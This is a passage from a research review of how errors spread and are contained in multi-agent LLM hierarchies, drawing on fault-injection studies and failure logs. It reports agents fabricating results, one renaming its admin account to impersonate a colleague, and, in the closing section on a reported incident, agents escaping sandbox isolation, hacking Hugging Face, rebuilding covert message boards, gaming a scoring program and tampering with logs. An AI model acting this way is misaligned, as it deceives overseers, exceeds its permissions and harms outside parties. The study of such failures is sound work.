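- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor briefs one worker, receives its evidence, and does the verifying and deciding itself.
- **Flat:** this is the sequential workflow with one addition. A direct link also carries the worker's evidence to the agent that makes the final decision.

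The last workflow is a chain with a second path for the evidence. Calling it "flat" is confusing because its agents don't talk to each other as equals.

The main test used six faults. One removed a request on its way to the worker. The other five affected the evidence the worker passed on: it was lost, arrived too late, was incomplete, contained false information, or was out of date. In the flat workflow, the copy on the direct link stayed undamaged.

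The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The choice of faults largely explains this gap, since five of the six occurred at the only point where the flat workflow had a backup path.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the worker's evidence at the handoff, the flat workflow succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either of the other two workflows. In matched runs, switching from the sequential to the flat workflow turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures. This advantage disappeared when they removed a message earlier in the process. The success rates of the three workflows then differed by at most 0.5 percentage points after a lost request and 0.7 after a lost tool result.

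In a smaller test, the flat workflow succeeded in all 18 runs when the researchers corrupted the evidence only on the main path. It failed in all 18 when they also corrupted the evidence on the direct link, which served as the spare path. The agents and connections were the same in both cases, but in the second the decision agent had no undamaged copy.

A system can also recover by looking for lost information again. In the website administration tasks, the worker opened one page after another, so it could lose a tool result and still find the information later. In 110 such runs with the DeepSeek model, the worker received a later copy of the table it needed in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later copy all failed. When the evidence was lost at the handoff instead, the system did not look for it again in any of the 110 runs, and none succeeded.

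The hierarchical workflow's 3.2% therefore applies to a supervisor with one worker, one path for evidence, and no automatic resending of lost messages. Many real harnesses would retry in case (a), where the revenue worker crashes. Separately, Zhou and colleagues tested resending and other protective measures.

Changing the model helped much less than adding the direct link, because even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive. In runs matched across all models and workflows, switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

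The researchers also ran 3,600 tests with faults in the underlying network, and 36.0% of the tests had no detectable effect on the agents. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. This fits the end-to-end argument of Saltzer and colleagues, since the network can't detect that a correctly delivered message is missing three facts.

### The second path mostly removes visible failures

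Zhou and colleagues count a failure as silent if the run continues after the fault without an immediate rejection or stop, and then fails. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the message | Closest type of worker fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence never arrived | Crash | 0% |
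| The evidence arrived too late | Late result | 0% |
| The evidence was out of date | Wrong value | 10.0% |
| The evidence contained false information | Wrong value | 26.3% |
| Part of the evidence was missing | Omission | 76.2% |

The verifiers often failed to detect missing evidence, which is surprising because omissions should be easier to find than wrong values. In one example, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields.

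However, that run's final answer was correct. It counted as a failure because the tests also required supporting evidence, so the 76.2% partly reflects how strictly the researchers defined success. The strict definition is reasonable for a credit report, since a supplier can't check an unsupported figure.

The second path made much less difference to silent failures than to visible ones. In the matched runs with complete records, 32.1% of flat runs failed, and 51.6% of those failures were silent. In the hierarchical workflow, 94.7% of runs failed, and 18.1% of those failures were silent. Multiplying these percentages gives the number of silent failures per 100 runs:

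| Workflow | All failures | Silent failures | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32.1 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| Sequential | 94.6 | 17.6 | 77.0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.7 | 17.1 | 77.6 |

Visible failures fell by about four fifths, but silent failures stayed at around 17 per 100 runs. A builder who looked only at the success rate would see a large improvement and miss the silent failures that remained.

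In the software repair tasks, the flat workflow failed in every run with incomplete evidence but in only 3.1% of runs with false information. It isn't clear why an undamaged copy didn't help more with incomplete messages. The decision agent may have had no reason to consult the second copy when the first looked complete. Or it may have used the second copy, but the tests still counted the run as a failure because the verifier had accepted incomplete evidence.

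The same could happen in the Arden task. If the debt worker's report leaves out one of the three loans, the finance manager may not notice. A complete copy in a shared folder helps only if the manager opens it and compares it with the report.

### Redundancy or rank

Both experiments fit the explanation that the agent making the final decision can withstand a fault if it has information about the right answer that didn't pass through the faulty part. MAD's judge has the other debater's answer, and the flat workflow's decision agent has the copy on the direct link. For broken code, a compiler's error message provides such information. The hierarchical workflow's supervisor, however, has only the damaged message.

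Having a higher-level agent seems to add little resilience by itself. The hierarchical and sequential workflows had almost the same success rate, although only the hierarchical one has a supervisor. Similarly, AgentVerse has a higher-level agent but lost as many points on code as MetaGPT, which has none.

A small test by Huang and colleagues suggests that having a leader may make a group slightly more resistant to faults. They gave 50 arithmetic questions to a leader coordinating three workers and to four agents that all exchanged answers. The group with a leader answered 18 questions correctly without faults and 15 or 14 with them, depending on how the faults were introduced. The group without a leader fell from 14 to 10 or 8. Both groups had several agents that could contribute answers, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the difference. But the drop was only one or two questions smaller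 with a leader, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

A better test would use the same agents in four arrangements: with and without a manager, and with one or two attempts at each subtask. Neither team did this, so the redundancy explanation is an inference from experiments that varied several things at once.

Redundancy can mean a second copy of a report or a second worker that does the task again. These protect against different faults:

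| Fault | A second copy of the report | A second revenue worker |
|---|---|---|
| The worker crashes before it reports | Doesn't help | Helps |
| The report gets lost on the way | Helps | Helps |
| The worker writes 48 million instead of 84 million | Doesn't help, because both copies contain 48 million | Helps if the second worker reports a different figure |
| The brief names Arden Freight | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, because both workers get the same brief |

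The flat workflow used a second copy, so its success shows protection against a damaged message but not against a worker that makes a mistake. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, MAD had a second worker, the kind of redundancy that case (b) requires.

Patel and colleagues found that agents running on the same model tend to be wrong in the same cases, so a second worker helps less if it uses the same model as the first.

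A disagreement between the workers shows only that 48 or 84 million must be wrong. The finance manager needs a third worker or another check of the accounts to find out which.

### Agents that make their own mistakes

Inserted faults may differ from the errors that agents make naturally. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared arrangements of agents without inserting faults. They tested the arrangements with nine models on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in total. They kept the instructions and tools the same and matched the computing budgets.

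This study is the source of the amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in records of the runs. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average and no system could fail 17 times as often.

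The study's success rates allow a direct comparison of failures:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give a slightly lower range, but both ranges are far below 17.2 and 4.4. In their statistical model, the amplification factor on its own had no significant relationship with performance. They think efficiency and coordination overhead better explain the differences between arrangements.

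The comparison between independent agents and a central coordinator is also better evidence about the effect of checking than about the effect of layers, because both arrangements have a component above the workers. With independent agents, that component joins their outputs without comparing them, while the central coordinator cross-checks the agents' reasoning before combining their results. Agents that debated as equals, with no manager, did about as well as those with a coordinator.

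Checking by a central coordinator reduced omissions more than calculation errors. A single agent left out information it already had in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% with a coordinator. Calculation errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units, fell from 20.9%–24.1% to 18.3%. A coordinator may notice a missing fact by reading other agents' reports, but those reports often contain nothing that would expose a wrong number.

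This may also explain why omissions were so hard to notice in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the supervisor had no second report to compare with the single worker's.

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the overall averages don't show. In financial analysis, the closest task to Arden's, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a central coordinator 63.1%. In a planning game where each step depended on the previous one, the coordinator lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A hierarchy can therefore be worth using for a credit report even if it isn't especially good at stopping errors from spreading, because separate agents can research different parts of the question.

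The study only weakly supports the redundancy explanation statistically. Kim and colleagues measured how much the agents' work overlapped and found that overlap had a small benefit, which grew with the number of agents. The effect was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many factors at once. Overlap is also an imperfect measure of useful redundancy, since two agents that make the same mistake overlap completely.

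### A merging agent can drop the truth

Managers protect against errors partly by omitting information, but they can also omit something important. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 900 tasks in software and data engineering. In some tasks, the researchers gave one agent a distinctive label, such as the code for a rule about storing personal data, and tracked how far it traveled toward the final agent.

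The researchers compared several arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent reads the output of one earlier agent. In a converging arrangement, at least one agent merges reports from several others, as the finance manager does. With GPT 4.1 mini, the label got 76% of the way through a chain on average but only 49% of the way through a converging arrangement. The converging arrangement was also the worst for the other three models.

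Longer routes alone don't explain the loss. With GPT 4.1 mini, 16% of handoffs in a chain dropped the label, compared with 33% in a converging arrangement. For Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, the model that preserved labels best, the shares were 3% and 16%.

Mazumder and colleagues examined 90 runs in which the label didn't get all the way through a converging arrangement. In 47 of them, the label reached the agent that merged the reports, but that agent left it out. In one such run, the merging agent received a report that labeled a rule to take software packages only from an approved private source as a "Critical Security Constraint". The agent then wrote a complete deployment plan that didn't mention the rule.

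In other tasks, the researchers gave one agent a false statement and counted how many later responses relied on it. False statements spread least in converging arrangements for all four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, they influenced 26% of later responses in a converging arrangement and 56% in a chain. For the other three models, the differences between arrangements weren't statistically significant.

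These results suggest that a merging agent tends to drop information that appears in only one report, whether it is true or false. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mazumder and colleagues designed different tasks for the chains and the converging arrangements. But the pattern resembles the trade-off in Rong He's model, in which layers protect the root from errors but also lose correct findings.

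This limits what redundancy can do in the Arden task. A second revenue worker helps the manager catch a wrong revenue figure by giving it two answers to compare. But the legal worker might be the only agent to find that a customer is suing Arden for 30 million euros. If the market manager gives more weight to facts that several workers report, it may leave the lawsuit out of its half page, and the root will receive no sign that anything is missing.

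## Experiments with a failing manager

A manager may notice when one of its workers fails. But when the manager makes a mistake, the mistake reaches the workers in a brief they have been instructed to carry out.

In case (c), the finance manager's briefs name the wrong company, Arden Freight, which makes both finance reports useless. Better workers wouldn't help, because they would still describe the wrong company. In case (b), the revenue worker's mistake makes only one number wrong.

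Managers make this kind of mistake in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ten failed runs of a system called CaptainAgent in which the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question.

### Faulty instructions in Camel and MetaGPT

Workers may follow a bad brief even when they can see the overall task. In Camel, one of the six systems that Huang and colleagues tested, a "user" agent gives instructions and an assistant carries them out. The assistant's prompt includes the overall task, so it has more information than the finance workers do. But the prompt forbids it to instruct the user agent. The prompt requires it to decline instructions that it can't perform for physical, moral or legal reasons or because it lacks the capability, but doesn't mention instructions that conflict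 with the task.

Huang and colleagues made either the instructing agent or the working agent faulty, in both Camel and MetaGPT. These are the scores for writing code:

| System | No fault | Faulty worker | Faulty instructing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 62.2 | 29.3 (assistant) | 25.3 (user agent) |
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 26.8 (coder) | 22.0 (product manager) |

A faulty instructing agent did more harm than a faulty worker in both systems, but the differences were only about seven and eight of the 164 programming problems. The comparison may also mix two methods. The paper attributes all four scores to AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions, but the two worker scores are identical to those it gives elsewhere for AutoInject, which alters messages. AutoInject did more damage to code on average with the same model, so using one method for both agents might show a larger gap.

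A second test used 50 arithmetic questions and AgentVerse, which answered 28% of them correctly without faults. Huang and colleagues then made the solver faulty, alone or together with one other agent:

| Faulty agents | Accuracy with AutoInject | Accuracy with AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Solver and critic | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Solver and planner | 12.0% | 2.0% |

With AutoInject, the system with a faulty critic and the system with a faulty planner differ by only one correct answer. With AutoTransform, the system with a faulty planner answered only one question correctly, six fewer than the system with a faulty critic. A planner with rewritten instructions may mislead the other agents more consistently than one whose messages contain scattered errors. But Huang and colleagues report no result for a faulty planner with a healthy solver, so the test can't show how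 much harm a faulty planner does by itself.

### Errors at the center and at the edge

The gap was much larger in the tests by Xie and colleagues. A false claim that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached at most 16% of them. The manager sends its claims directly to all the other agents, but a worker's claim can spread only if the manager adopts it.

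This difference is larger than the one Huang and colleagues found, partly because the two experiments measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted a claim. Huang and colleagues scored the final program, which one faulty coder can ruin even if no other agent adopts its mistake. A manager's error can therefore spread several times as far as another agent's and still lower the final score by only a few points more.

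Reviewer agents did not reliably stop false claims from spreading. When Xie and colleagues introduced a false claim through the first agent in each of six frameworks, it reached every agent in five of them, including some with reviewer or quality-assurance roles. A reviewer working from the same contaminated material may have nothing to check the claim against.

Among newer experiments, the one by Yu and colleagues comes closest to testing a failing manager. They found that an error in shared material did far more harm than an error at a single agent. Even their largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, which had the highest accuracy in every arrangement before they added errors, lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was in the shared material.

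The drop in accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. With an older model, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. As with a wrong brief from the root, every agent received the same error. But the error came from the input, so the experiment doesn't show whether workers would trust a manager's mistake more or less than one in a document.

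A missing brief is much easier to detect than a wrong one. When Zhou and colleagues removed a request on its way to the worker, only 2.3% of the resulting failures were silent. A fault on the way down was not always worse than one on the way up. In website administration tasks with the DeepSeek model, the hierarchical workflow succeeded in 94.6% of matched runs after losing a request but in none after losing the worker's evidence. In three other kinds of task, no matched run succeeded after a lost request. Zhou and colleagues didn't interfere with the message that starts the workflow or test a request that arrives with the wrong content, as in case (c).

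Studies that assign blame for failed tasks disagree about how often managers cause them, which is a separate question from how much harm managers do. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most failures to the managing agent and 32.4% to the agents that carry out the work. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18% to 29% of failures to managing or planning agents and about half to agents that do hands-on work such as browsing the web or editing code. The two papers examined different systems, so both could be right.

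### How often later agents correct the first

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures what happens after a mistake in the first step of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner answers a multiple-choice question instead of writing a plan. The executor answers the same question after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic gives the final answer after seeing both. All three also see the original question.

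Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions, which makes 5,384 cases. The planner's error rate varied from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on questions from standardized tests. Barrak's error counts and final accuracies give these totals for all eight combinations:

| Questions | Wrong first answers | Wrong final answers | Net reduction |
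|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized tests | 377 | 228 | 40% |
| Programming | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| Logic | 478 | about 436 | about 9% |
| All | 901 | about 692 | about 23% |

The net reduction understates how many answers the later agents corrected, because these agents also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Barrak's correction rates are percentages of all cases, not of wrong first answers, and they match the totals for the standardized tests exactly. On those tests, executors and critics made 179 corrections and made a correct answer wrong 30 times.

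Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures begin with the planner. For the standardized tests, the same rates imply that all three agents were wrong in at least 198 of the 228 final failures (87%). The study attributes every such failure to the planner, but some of these questions may have been hard enough that the executor and critic would have got them wrong without seeing the planner's answer. Rerunning the executor and critic without that answer would show how much it misled them.

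Barrak also compared this pipeline, which passes answers on in a structured format and records each step, with a simpler version. For three Claude agents on programming questions, accuracy rose from 61.4% in the simpler version to 97.6% in the structured one. Checking by the later agents can explain only a small part of this gain, because Claude's first answers in the structured version were already right 96% of the time.

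The executor in this pipeline has the original question, which the finance workers lack, and it still leaves many errors in place.

### Who can catch the root's error

The root may notice if the finance manager writes the wrong name. But if the root writes "Arden Freight" in the briefs for both managers, all six agents below it work on the wrong company. Their reports agree, and no agent above the root reads the result. Only someone or something that has the supplier's original words and doesn't assume the root's briefs are correct can catch the error.

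The harness could let workers object by copying the supplier's question into every brief and telling them to stop if the two conflict. For a question of one or two sentences, this adds very few tokens. False alarms are a bigger problem. A competitor worker might reject a sensible brief about a rival food company because the supplier never mentioned that company. A worker's objection also has to reach someone other than the manager that wrote the brief, because that manager may just repeat its instruction.

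Barrak's results suggest that the balance between useful and harmful objections varies a lot. On the standardized tests, Claude as executor corrected 79 wrong answers and spoiled 2 right ones, while GPT-4o corrected 12 and spoiled 7. In half of GPT-4o's cases, the planner also ran on GPT-4o, so shared mistakes may explain some of the difference. Huang and colleagues tested telling agents to challenge each other's work, but with faulty workers rather than a faulty instructing agent.

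A second option is a separate reviewer that reads the supplier's question and the root's briefs before any work starts. The harness has to give it the question directly, because the root's restatement could already contain the wrong name. In the Arden task, the reviewer would have two short briefs to check. It could also check the managers' four briefs, which would catch a mistake by the finance manager but delay the workers further.

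When a check catches an error early, less work has to be redone because less depends on the error. In one test by Xie and colleagues, an intervention at the second step came after an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step. In the Arden task, a reviewer that catches the wrong name in the root's briefs saves the work of six agents. A reviewer that reads only the final report can still catch it, but the system then has to redo everything.

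Barrak's full pipeline gives a rough upper estimate of how much review adds to cost and running time. It cost about two to three times as much as a simple single-model baseline, and the median time rose from about 2 seconds in light settings to 20–25 seconds in heavier ones. A single check of two briefs should add far less.

A reviewer can also be wrong. Claude as critic corrected 16 answers on the standardized tests but introduced errors into 10 others. In the test by Huang and colleagues, adding a faulty critic to a faulty solver lowered accuracy from 20% to 14%. If the reviewer can rewrite the root's briefs, its mistakes reach every agent, just as the root's do. Limiting the reviewer to stopping the run and asking for a decision is safer, though someone then has to spend time on each false alarm.

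That someone could be the supplier, who knows which company the question is about. If the root shows its plan, including the company's full name, before sending any briefs, the supplier can spot "Arden Freight" in seconds. Other faults in a plan are harder to see. Reid and colleagues (2026) point out that long-term planning has no ground truth for checking whether a plan is the best one. For example, the supplier may not realize that splitting the work into finance and market leaves nobody to check Arden's payment record.

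Asking a person also delays the work and takes up that person's attention. *MAESTRO* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-agent systems, cites a finding that almost half of the applications run fewer than five steps before they ask for human evaluation. At that rate, the supplier would have to respond many times while seven agents worked on one credit report. Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight can become saturated, and a person who approves dozens of plans a day may stop reading the names. Asking once, before the root sends its first briefs, would take much less of the supplier's time.

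The supplier is also the only one of the three who can catch a mistake in the original question. If the supplier typed "Arden Freight" by accident, the workers and the reviewer would find that the briefs match the question.

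## Records of failed runs and a real incident

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which fault to introduce and where. Logs of ordinary runs show which faults agents produce on their own and how other agents respond. Most of this evidence comes from two public collections. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 adds a case from outside the benchmarks, though a different kind of boundary failed there.

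### Two collections of logs

The larger collection is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with more than 150 logs from five agent systems and recorded every kind of failure they found. When three experts first applied the same definitions independently, their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.88 after they rewrote, split and merged the definitions.

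The result was 14 types of failure in three groups:

- **Specification:** for example, an agent ignores part of the task, repeats steps, or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Coordination between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information, or continues without asking about something unclear.
- **Verification:** an agent stops too early, doesn't check the result, or checks it wrongly.

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection has since grown to 1,642 logs from seven systems, and a language model assigned the labels. Rong He's estimate of how often briefs go off target also relies on MAST data.

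A MAST label describes how a run failed but not where the error started. Suppose the finance manager approves the wrong figure of 48 million in one run and a report on Arden Freight in another. Both count as incorrect verification, although they need different checks.

Unlike the first collection, Who&When is an attempt to locate the error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four workers, including one that browses the web and one that writes code. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled separately for each question.

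For each run, three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. The experts read the logs to judge this, which took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

A Magentic-One run shows why it is difficult to assign blame for a failure. The task required a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted this condition at step 14, the web worker overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, say it is unclear whether the orchestrator or the worker was at fault. For containment, it matters more that the orchestrator had noted the condition, yet it had no effect on what the worker did.

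### One run, step by step

The paper that follows errors most closely is *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It introduces its method with a run by a single agent in a simulated software company:

1. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It should then download the code and start a server.
2. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up in the directory, it opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner".
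3. It sends its question to a different colleague, but addresses the message to Alex.
4. It now proceeds as if it had asked Alex. Two of the results it receives contain evidence of the mistake, but it doesn't react to them.
5. For the remaining 81 turns, it reports that it is waiting for a reply. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded and the account still under the wrong name.

Nothing crashed in this run. If the agent had been a worker, its manager would have received a believable status report, "waiting for Alex". A time limit would eventually have ended the wait without restoring the account's name, so a replacement worker might have mistaken that account for the real Alex.

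### Where errors start and how far they travel

The paper analyzes 95 failed runs, of which 29 came from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and seven from the MAST collection. For each run, it records the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then traces how the run reused the wrong information until it ended or delivered its final answer.

Most errors started early. In the Who&When runs, the median error started 18% of the way through, or at step 9 of a 50-step run. Across the whole sample, runs reused the wrong information at a median of five points, or hops, between the fault and the final symptom. The number of hops depends partly on the definition of the symptom, which is always the final answer or the end of the run.

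Some hops stay within one agent, so five hops don't necessarily mean five boundaries between agents. But in the most common route, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and then an agent acted on it.

In 40 of the 95 runs, the original fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In 10, an agent misread or dropped something it had received, as the revenue worker does in case (b). Only 8 runs started with a fault in a tool, an interface or an outside system. Such faults may be rare, or agents may recover from most of them, so that the runs succeed and are left out of a collection of failures.

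The results also differ between the two main systems:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analyzed | 29 | 59 |
| Median steps from the fault to the final symptom | 18 | 5 |
| An agent made something up at the start of the error | 7% | 39% |
| The fault entered before work on the task began | 0% | 20% |
| The log contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
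| The harness issued an answer that no agent wrote | 55% | 0% |

The faults that entered before work began were mostly the wrong briefs from CaptainAgent managers described earlier.

The analysis also supports the criticism that a failure label is a poor guide to the cause. The annotator found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in another 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misreading in four and a defective brief in two. A builder who adds another reviewer in response to this label still has to decide what that reviewer should check.

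Most of these failures would also have been hard for a user to recognize, because the system delivered a wrong result in 72 of the 95 runs and gave no answer to the task in the other 23.

### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already in the log when the error occurred. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

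An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of them, the agent that made the error or its orchestrator detected the problem, and in another nine, a tool or verifier did. A response, usually a retry or a new plan, followed in 34 runs, including some without a clearly flagged problem. None of these responses removed all the wrong information, though four removed part of it.

Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, keeps a progress ledger that can detect when the system is repeating itself. The orchestrator then typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. In the Arden task, this would be as if the finance manager detected that its search for the cause of the sales collapse was making no progress and started a different search. Its context would still contain the collapse, which exists only because of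 the 48 million.

These figures come only from failed runs, so the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent notices evidence against an error and corrects it, or a response removes the wrong information, the run may well succeed and be left out of the sample. The researchers also selected an error whose consequences reached the end of the run, so it would be surprising if many responses had removed it.

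In 11 runs from Who&When, the researchers placed the origin of the failure later than the step that human experts had marked as decisive. In most of these runs, the agents had repaired the error the experts named, and a different error caused the failure.

Evidence from a wider set of runs suggests that agents check each other's claims too little. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs, not only failed ones. Their agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in the logs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. When an agent noticed a contradiction, it often took no action.

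In one example, an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. False reports like this led the other agents to stop trying too. In another example, a lead agent stated in a legal document that it had not reviewed an expert report because the report was "not provided". Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent. A degraded result with a note about what is missing is a form of containment, but this note was misleading.

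The agents in that study worked for different people or organizations, such as a buyer and a seller, and had no common manager. Workers and managers in one hierarchy share a goal, which might make them even less likely to check each other, but the study can't establish that.

### When starting again would help

Replacing a failed worker with one that has a fresh context helps only if the fresh context removes the error. The researchers judged that restoring the agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. In the remaining four, shared information was already contaminated, and restoring one agent would not have corrected it.

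The researchers also judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, and that settling the terms of the task before work began could have done so in 64. They reached these numbers by reading the logs and didn't rerun the agents with either measure in place. A reviewer with access to the evidence might still have overlooked it, as many of the agents did.

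### The answer that no agent wrote

While reading the Magentic-One logs, the researchers kept finding the same unusual ending:

1. The orchestrator sends a routine request to its language model to update the progress ledger.
2. The company that provides the model runs a content filter, which rejects the request and returns an error.
3. The orchestrator crashes.
4. The harness prints a "final answer" anyway, although none of the agents has produced one.

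A simple text search of all 184 logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%). The harness issued such an answer in 25 of those 26 runs. None of the 126 CaptainAgent runs ended this way.

Here the harness turned a crash into a wrong value at the last boundary before the user. The provider had returned an error message, the kind of signal that makes crashes easy to contain. If the harness had passed it on, the run would have stopped with a notice that something had failed. Because it did not, the user would have seen what looked like an ordinary answer. Improving the agents would not fix this, because the fault was in the software around them.

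The finding also affects research based on Who&When. In 21 of the 25 runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web worker. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier. But by the collection's definition, the mistake was decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and the filter might have ended the corrected run too. Programs trained on these labels to identify the responsible agent may learn to blame a worker for a rejected request.

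### What these logs can't establish

Claude annotated the 95 runs. A separate instance read each log in full and filled in a form, citing a specific step or line for each event so that readers could check it. The researchers report no test of how well its judgments agree with those of people using the same form. Its starting points were within one step of the human labels in 52 of 88 runs, but Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

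This kind of annotation warrants caution. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models, mostly older ones, to find the decisive step in Who&When, their best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2%. The newer method from Wang and colleagues reached 77.6% for the agent and 29.3% for the step on the Magentic-One runs when it was also given the correct answer to the question. *MAESTRO* reports that language models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same material and definitions.

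The exact position of each error is therefore uncertain. The evidence for the harness fault is more reliable, because the researchers found the fault by searching the logs for fixed text rather than asking a model to interpret them.

A larger problem is that a collection of failed runs can't show how often a system contains faults. Suppose one hierarchy contains 905 of 1,000 faults and another contains five of 100, and each uncontained fault causes one failed run. The first contains about 90% of its faults and the second 5%, but a researcher who has only the failed runs sees 95 uncontained faults in both cases.

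Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps to some extent to explain failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to both. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition alone does little to explain why a run failed. The difference was much larger for incorrect verification, which occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, however, it occurred in half of the successful runs. Some of those runs may have contained a harmless error, and others may have had no error for the verifier to miss.

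To measure containment, researchers would need to know about all faults, including those in successful runs. With fault injection, they know which faults they introduced. To find natural faults, they would have to search the logs of successful runs as thoroughly as those of failed runs.

The tasks in the 95 runs were also narrow, consisting of questions and programming problems in closed environments. None of the runs changed an outside system, so they can't show what happens when someone notices a mistake only after agents have placed an order or sent an email.

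### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that happened while the company was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the main model involved was an internal research model. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

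For the question of isolation, the important part is what happened between the agents. OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and meant to keep them apart. But they all had legitimate access to a common software service. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, summarize what followed:

1. Agents began to use the common service as a message board.
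2. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the tests continued.
3. OpenAI later stopped the experiments and wiped the service.
4. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, also examined the incident, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. Redwood Research's online version of the report (2026) gives a longer period, starting on June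 26.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents worked together for days to make the test's scoring program accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. Tampering is a further problem for research that relies on logs, because agents that can alter a log can also remove the evidence of an error.

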